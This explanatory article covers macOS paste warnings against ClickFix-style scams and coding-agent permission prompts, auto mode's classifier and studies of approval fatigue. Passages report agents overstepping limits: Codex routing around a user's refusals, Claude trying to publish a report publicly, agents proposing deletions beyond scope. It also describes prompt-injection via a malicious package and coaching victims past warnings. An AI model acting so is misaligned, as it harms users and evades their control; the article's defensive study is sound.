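These conditions assume that people who use Terminal know how to use it, which was probably fair before chatbots began suggesting commands. Someone who pastes a line from ChatGPT every couple of weeks never goes 30 days without opening Terminal, even if they understand none of what they paste. A non-developer who installed VS Code to try vibe coding is exempt as well. The warning therefore works best for a person's first AI-suggested command and may not appear for later ones.

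The 24-hour exemption also means that some people who need the warning don't see it. According to 9to5Mac, the MacBook Neo attracted many first-time Mac owners, and some of them had already fallen for instructions to paste commands. People install their usual software on their first day with a new computer, and the criminals behind the fake Claude guides advertised to people who were installing software.

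The warning covers commands copied from a chatbot open in a browser, because it covers browsers. It is less clear whether it also covers commands copied from a chatbot's own desktop app. Apple's support page on the alerts lists a "chat agent" as a possible source, but the security guide doesn't mention chatbot apps.

### Early reports that macOS judged the command

Apple explained the feature only after releasing it. The first reports mostly guessed that macOS was inspecting the commands, which was a natural reading of an alert headed "Possible malware". MacRumors reported in *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* that "certain commands" set off the warning, but couldn't determine which. heise online wrote in *Attacks via Terminal* that the warning would appear when macOS detected problematic code, and AppleInsider thought it probably depended on the instruction.

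In *Saving us from ourselves?*, the blogger Dr. Drang tested the warning by putting two risky commands on a web page and copying them from Safari into Terminal. One deleted a test folder, and the other downloaded a script that did the same. Both ran without a warning, and Drang asked, "Is there any protection here at all?" Drang evidently uses Terminal often, so the Mac was almost certainly exempt from the warning.

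Codega explained the result in a summary that credits another researcher's findings, and Apple's guide now confirms that the warning appears "regardless of the contents". The misunderstanding persisted in September, when Chris wrote that the content decides whether a user gets a warning or a block. This could do some harm, because a person who thinks macOS reads every command may take the absence of a warning as approval.

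macOS does receive the pasted text. In *No Paste for You!*, the security researcher Wardle (2026) examined the system on a test Mac and found that macOS notifies XProtect of each paste, including the source app, the destination app and the text itself. Wardle then wrote a small program that received the same notices and displayed the text pasted in a simulated attack.

Apple doesn't let other companies' security tools use these notices. In February, before macOS 26.4 came out, Wardle added a similar protection to BlockBlock, a free tool from Objective-See, the non-profit foundation that publishes Wardle's work. BlockBlock has to watch for the keys people press to paste, which Wardle considers decent but less reliable. If Apple let outside tools use its notices, they could warn people whom Apple exempts.

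### Three campaigns under Apple's conditions

The published accounts don't describe how victims reacted to the new protections, so whether these protections would have stopped the attacks on chatbot pages can only be inferred.

The disk-space infection happened before these protections existed. On macOS 26.4, the victim would probably have seen the warning, since they copied the command from a web page. This assumes they had no developer tools and hadn't opened Terminal in the previous month, neither of which Huntress reports. The warning would have been especially relevant because it names chat agents as a source of harmful commands. XProtect might also have blocked the command. The Mac had to decode the script's address to connect, and XProtect could have checked the address then, but this would have worked only if Apple already knew the address or recognised what the malware was doing.

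The fake Claude guides appeared in May and June 2026, when updated Macs already had both protections. Trend Micro believes the criminals wanted to reach developers, most of whom would have been exempt from the warning because they have developer tools and open Terminal regularly. People who had never programmed and were searching for a way to download Claude would usually have seen it. The second protection makes no exception for developers, so it could have blocked the command for both groups.

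None of this helps the people who reached the fake security check through "Plus 5.6", the custom GPT, because they used Windows.

Under these conditions, someone who rarely uses Terminal gets the same warning for malware and for a ChatGPT command that mistakenly deletes the wrong folder. But the warning is about scammers, and a user who asked ChatGPT directly has good reason to think no scammer is involved. The second protection probably wouldn't react, since commands are routinely used to delete files.

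### One click past the warning

The warning's obvious weakness is that users can bypass it with one click on Paste Anyway. Apple advises people to click it only if they are certain the command comes from a trusted source. The person with the full disk thought the command came from ChatGPT and might have felt certain that the source could be trusted. Apple also tells people not to paste a command unless they know what it does, which would rule out nearly every command for an ordinary user.

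Someone following legitimate instructions, such as those for installing Homebrew on its home page, could get the same warning and would be right to click through it. The Eclectic Light Company describes a network security notice in which Apple itself told administrators to copy and paste a command that was almost impossible to understand. Oakley compares this to a ClickFix attack and calls it bad practice.

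The argument for the warning is that it interrupts a process that depends on people not stopping to think. One MacRumors reader described an older relative who had given her card details to a fake Apple support line. The reader wrote that everything on a computer looks strange to such a person, so an odd pop-up raises no suspicion, but that a warning about the specific situation "might well save a few people". This seems right, because the warning describes what people are doing at that moment, unlike a general warning about AI mistakes.

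An attacker can also prepare the victim for the warning. A page that looks like a chatbot's answer could say that macOS will show a routine alert and that the user should click Paste Anyway. Criminals used a similar tactic when they taught people to right-click unsigned apps. Because Apple's warning describes this kind of page, some readers would presumably become suspicious. Such instructions can't get a victim past the second protection, which has no button to click, but they could send the victim to Script Editor instead.

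Apple has since added a defence that doesn't depend on the user's decision. According to Apple's notes for macOS 27, quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026), XProtect may now restrict access to app data that malware commonly targets. This might limit what data-stealing malware can take after a user lets it in by clicking Paste Anyway. The rules initially cover only eight apps, and The Eclectic Light Company reports that they seem to work only on macOS 27, which doesn't run on Intel Macs.

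Frequent Terminal users have the opposite complaint. One MacRumors reader objected to security features that get in the way "when you know what you're doing", and another asked for a setting to turn the warning off. Apple's conditions for showing the warning largely resolve this complaint, since most frequent users will never see it. Its rarity should also help the people who do see it, because they are less likely to get used to dismissing it, as happens with frequent prompts.

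A third reader wanted the warning to show the text about to be pasted into Terminal. A web page can display one command and put something else on the clipboard. An ordinary user couldn't interpret the command, but could at least notice that it differed from the one on the page.

Neither of Apple's two pages on the protections reports how many people heed the warning. Attacks have continued. SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) describes ClickLock, which begins with a pasted Terminal command and hit at least 100 victims in 33 countries in about two months. If the victim refuses to enter a password, the malware keeps closing the Finder, the browser and other essential apps for up to 83 hours. The report doesn't specify which version of macOS the victims had or whether they saw a warning, so it doesn't show that the warning failed.

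A useful measurement would have to separate harmful commands from harmless ones, because if most people clicked Paste Anyway, that might only mean that most were installing legitimate software.

### Windows and browsers

Windows Terminal, a newer program for typing commands on Windows, warns the user if pasted text contains a line break, according to text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024). A line break can act like pressing Enter, so without a warning the command might run as soon as it's pasted. The blog points out that the warning helps only someone who suspects an attack and doesn't press Enter, but a fraudulent page tells people to press it.

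Many ClickFix pages send people to the Run box instead. Microsoft suggests that organisations block it for employees who don't need it. Capstone Technologies Group's *Huntress Managed ESPM Attack Reduction Disrupts ClickFix PowerShell Abuse* describes a Huntress product that does this for people who never use it. The reasoning is similar to Apple's, but home users have no IT department to set up the block. TWiT, a podcast network, argues that Microsoft should build protection into Windows because the people most at risk rarely know about or install separate tools.

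Browsers can act earlier, when the user copies the command. In July 2026, Opera introduced Paste Protect, which looks for signs of malicious scripts in copied text on Windows, macOS and Linux. According to the security company Aviatrix, it blocks the copying and shows a warning. Google announced a related feature for Chrome in October. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the feature alerts people who have copied a malicious command.

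These checks could protect people whom Apple's warning misses, including Windows users and Mac users who open Terminal every week. Unlike Apple's warning, they depend on recognising a harmful command, so a disguised one may get past them. Chrome's check also raises a privacy concern, because the browser can send copied text to Google (Gangwar, 2026, *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*), and people copy private messages and passwords as well as commands. The feature is part of Enhanced Protection, an optional mode that more than a billion people had turned on by 2025, according to a Google announcement reposted as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*.

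All of these paste and copy checks depend on a person moving the command from one window to another. When a coding agent runs a command itself, the user's chance to stop it is the agent's permission prompt.

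## Permission prompts in coding agents

Permission prompts are a common safeguard in AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found them in 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined. A single request to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Apple's paste warning, by contrast, appears so rarely that people have little chance to get used to it.

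### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of plans, the outlines of work that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively.

On its own, the 97% is weak evidence of that, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 999, or 99.9%, and someone who approved everything would approve 100%. Real users refuse about 30, nearly all of them harmless commands that they presumably don't want. The figure doesn't show whether the dangerous command is among those 30.

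The comparison with plans is also hard to interpret. Plans can be wrong in many ways unrelated to safety, so people might reject more plans than commands even if they read both equally carefully. Plans may also be easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary language. But the 39% does show that users don't approve everything Claude proposes.

People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can delete files as easily as `rm` can. The 97%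 figure excludes commands that ran without a prompt.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

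Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, a Claude setting in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, so a human reviewer would have added very little to the automated check.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start.

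The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at stake. Someone whose own files were at risk might well read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

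These limits don't offer much reassurance about ordinary users. A chart caption reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the testers as developers, so most of them could probably have recognised the danger if they had read the prompt. Having more to lose might make an ordinary user look harder at a command, but it wouldn't help them understand it.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

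scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Some commands are routine, and others would destroy files or send secrets to a stranger. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, far less than the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed.

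Players of the game had been warned about threats, whereas the testers thought they were there to write code. Threats were also common in the game, at about 34% of the commands, so it helped to be suspicious.

Out of 1,000 commands from the game, a reviewer who catches two-thirds of threats and wrongly blocks one safe command in five would block about 227 threats and 132 safe commands, so most of their refusals would be right. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, the same reviewer would wrongly block about 300 safe commands for every threat stopped. Each refusal interrupts the agent's work, and a reviewer whose refusals are nearly always mistaken will probably stop refusing.

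Players both approved dangerous commands and blocked safe ones. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although deleting that folder is a normal way to clear old build files. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that accessed things outside the task, such as stored login keys.

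The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs the script named "analyze" in the project's settings file. Such a script might ordinarily measure the size of a program, but the one in the game also sent data to an outside address. The game displayed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt. Across three commands of this form, players missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that tried to steal data or run an attacker's code.

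A programmer who recognizes a command that runs a script could still be wrong about what it does, because the agent might have changed the script a few minutes earlier. An ordinary user could be wrong about what nearly any command does.

### How practitioners handle the requests

Practitioners' own accounts suggest that many of them read permission requests selectively. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 107 software practitioners in which 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for the paper complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

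The practitioners focus on requests that seem risky. Three-quarters look more carefully when an agent requests permission to write, delete or gain extra rights, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds are less likely to approve something that doesn't fit the task. These shortcuts are sensible but depend on recognising what kind of action the command performs. An ordinary user who doesn't understand a command can't tell whether it fits the task they set.

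One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers suggest that users should be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may approve requests because they are tired or have a deadline.

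### How auto mode decides

Auto mode removes most permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a middle way between approving every change and skipping the checks. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the main individual and team plans on August 14, 2026.

When Claude proposes an action, any permission rules the user has written apply first. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would bypass the check. Some low-risk actions also skip the check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these include reading and editing files inside the project.

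A second AI model, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls the classifier, reviews most of the rest. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It first quickly approves whatever looks safe, then reasons about the remaining actions before allowing or blocking them. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not the results of those actions. If Claude lists the contents of a folder and then tries to delete the folder, the classifier receives both commands but not the list of files.

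When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. An ordinary user may then have to judge actions that the classifier blocked as too risky.

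Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they don't mean that 6.3% of all manual sessions go badly wrong. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grading scale suits companies better than households. Its example of serious harm is deleting records from a live business database, and it isn't clear how the scale would rate the loss of someone's photos. Still, the gap held at every severity level and is consistent with the tester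 study.

Anthropic's results on prompt injection are weaker evidence of how well the check works. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. But most of the protection in this test came from the models, since such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same models with permission checks switched off.

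In an update on October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the main individual and team plans. This extends auto mode to many people who have never used a terminal. All the safety data in the article comes from Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well auto mode works for tasks such as tidying a desktop.

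### Commands that auto mode lets through

Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Willison agrees that it is better than asking people to approve everything, but wants more independent confirmation that it works, especially against prompt injection. His example is a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second package before running a routine test. The command would look like ordinary setup work, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it. A researcher has since found a way past auto mode's check.

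Auto mode does much worse when an action is dangerous because it crosses a limit that nobody stated. To test this, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, created AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs on a server or clearing out old files, with requests that are deliberately vague about what the agent may touch. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of numbered jobs. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. One agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and its permission check approved the deletion.

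Claude Code's check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of the 52 that stayed within it (37%). These rates are too close to show that the check distinguished between the two kinds. The other two products missed even more out-of-scope actions.

The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and reran the checks on the same actions, the results improved greatly. The checks can give different results for the same action, so the starting figure for Claude Code in the table differs from the 13 in 24 above.

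| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model for the check didn't produce this improvement. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many out-of-scope actions as before. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give any verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. It also blocked many more permitted actions.

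Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

The test is consistent with the 89% from Anthropic's study because the two measure different things. The testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while the AmPermBench commands would have been fine on other files. The numbers for Claude Code are small, and the researchers took the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, whereas a real user might forget one.

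The results fit Wang and colleagues' argument in May that even a perfect model can't supply information that only the user has. They conclude that people must stay involved in security decisions. This seems right for deciding what an agent may access, but the tester study suggests that approving commands one at a time is a poor way to involve people.

### Rules that users write in advance

One alternative is to let people set the limits once, in plain language, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in August in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Of the participants in these studies, they are the closest to ordinary users.

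Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages. Every permission prompt described the action in plain language.

The first group approved or refused each action themselves. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones. Unlike Anthropic's auto mode, this model could not block actions itself. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

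| Group | Unnecessary actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model passes some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes four rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unnecessary actions. They blocked significantly fewer than the first group, but their difference from the second group wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time when the time spent writing them was included.

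The rules did so little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which only postponed the decision. The 35 people in this group faced 245 unnecessary actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

The people who wrote rules approved a larger share of those prompts than the other groups did, for all seven actions. Yan can't explain why. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. People in all three groups felt similarly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

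In this study, choosing "ask" often led to approval, although it seems like a cautious compromise. When prompts came up for actions that participants had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved 24 of 56. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unnecessary action of that kind without preventing any necessary one, yet only ten of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known that in advance, and a blanket ban can also block useful actions. Someone who forbids all deletion, for example, can't have the assistant remove duplicate photos.

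The study, including questionnaires, took people about 11 minutes on average and put nobody's money or files at risk. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar among earlier participants. The four categories may have been too broad, and people might commit more readily to a narrower rule, such as never deleting anything from a particular folder.

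### Approval based on what the command did

Plain-language rules and prompts work only if the software can determine what an action will do, which can be hard to tell from the text of a shell command. For example, `make clean && make` is commonly used to delete old build files and rebuild a program. But a separate file defines what the command does, as with `npm run`, so in some projects it may also delete the source code and its history.

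Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper first saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command with the internet disconnected and records what happens. From that record, it writes a short report of which files the command changed or deleted, whether the command read any passwords or keys, and whether it tried to connect to another computer. An AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason, so it can try something else.

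YoloFS also tracks what commands change, but it leaves the final decision to the user, while Caper has a separate model judge each command.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asks for something routine, such as a build, but the tool that does it also destroys a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without any approval step, 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode, 35.3% with YoloFS and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins. Without the report, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of them because it could not tell a harmless tool from a harmful one.

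In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database, but the agent's command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which led the model to refuse the command. The agent then backed up the database and updated it without deleting anything.

On a second set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. Caper's decisions took about three seconds, roughly as long as without the report.

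The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode. The researchers ran it with an agent model from the Chinese company Z.ai and a small OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figures don't measure how it performs for Anthropic's customers. They also wrote the 102 tasks to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command. But such cases do occur, and a better model given only the text would still have the same problem with the twins.

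Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, so it has to block commands from accessing the internet while it tests them. Many ordinary commands, including those that install software, need a connection, and allowing them requires exceptions. A malicious program could also do nothing harmful until it was out of the sandbox. The infostealer in the disk-space guide already checked whether it was running on a real Mac.

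### Approval by people who can't read the command

A prompt that shows only the command is close to useless to an ordinary user, who can't judge the command. Even the professionals, who presumably could judge it, mostly didn't. Auto mode is a clear improvement because it can stop an obviously destructive command without requiring the user to understand anything. Caper would require just as little of the user and would catch some harm that auto mode can't detect, but it is a research prototype that runs in a programmer's sandbox.

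These checks lack information about what the user wants to keep, which a person can supply without reading code. Naming the exact target seems to help a great deal. In the original AmPermBench test, Claude Code proposed no out-of-scope action in the 32 requests that named the target, but proposed one in 38% of those that gave only a range of job numbers. Someone who wants a desktop tidied could name the folders that Claude may change and say that it must not delete any others. Agents sometimes ignore instructions or lose them in a long session, so this doesn't replace a backup.

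Prompts could also be more useful if they described consequences. In Yan's study, people without software backgrounds who saw every action described in plain language blocked about 60% of the unnecessary ones. This suggests that ordinary users can make these judgements when they understand the question, although the figure isn't comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because the actions in Yan's study were milder and more than a third of them were unnecessary.

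The description has to be accurate, though. Yan also built a program that uses an AI model to sort an agent's tools into categories, such as deleting or spending, based on the tools' descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule that relied on these categories missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Shell commands would be harder to sort this way, because the shell is a single tool that can do almost anything.

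A report like Caper's could supply a more reliable description, since it records what the command did. A prompt could then show the user that a command will delete a folder called "photos" with 15,000 files in it, and whether they can get the files back. Neither Yan nor Wu and colleagues tested such a prompt. It would have to appear rarely, or people would learn to click through it as well.
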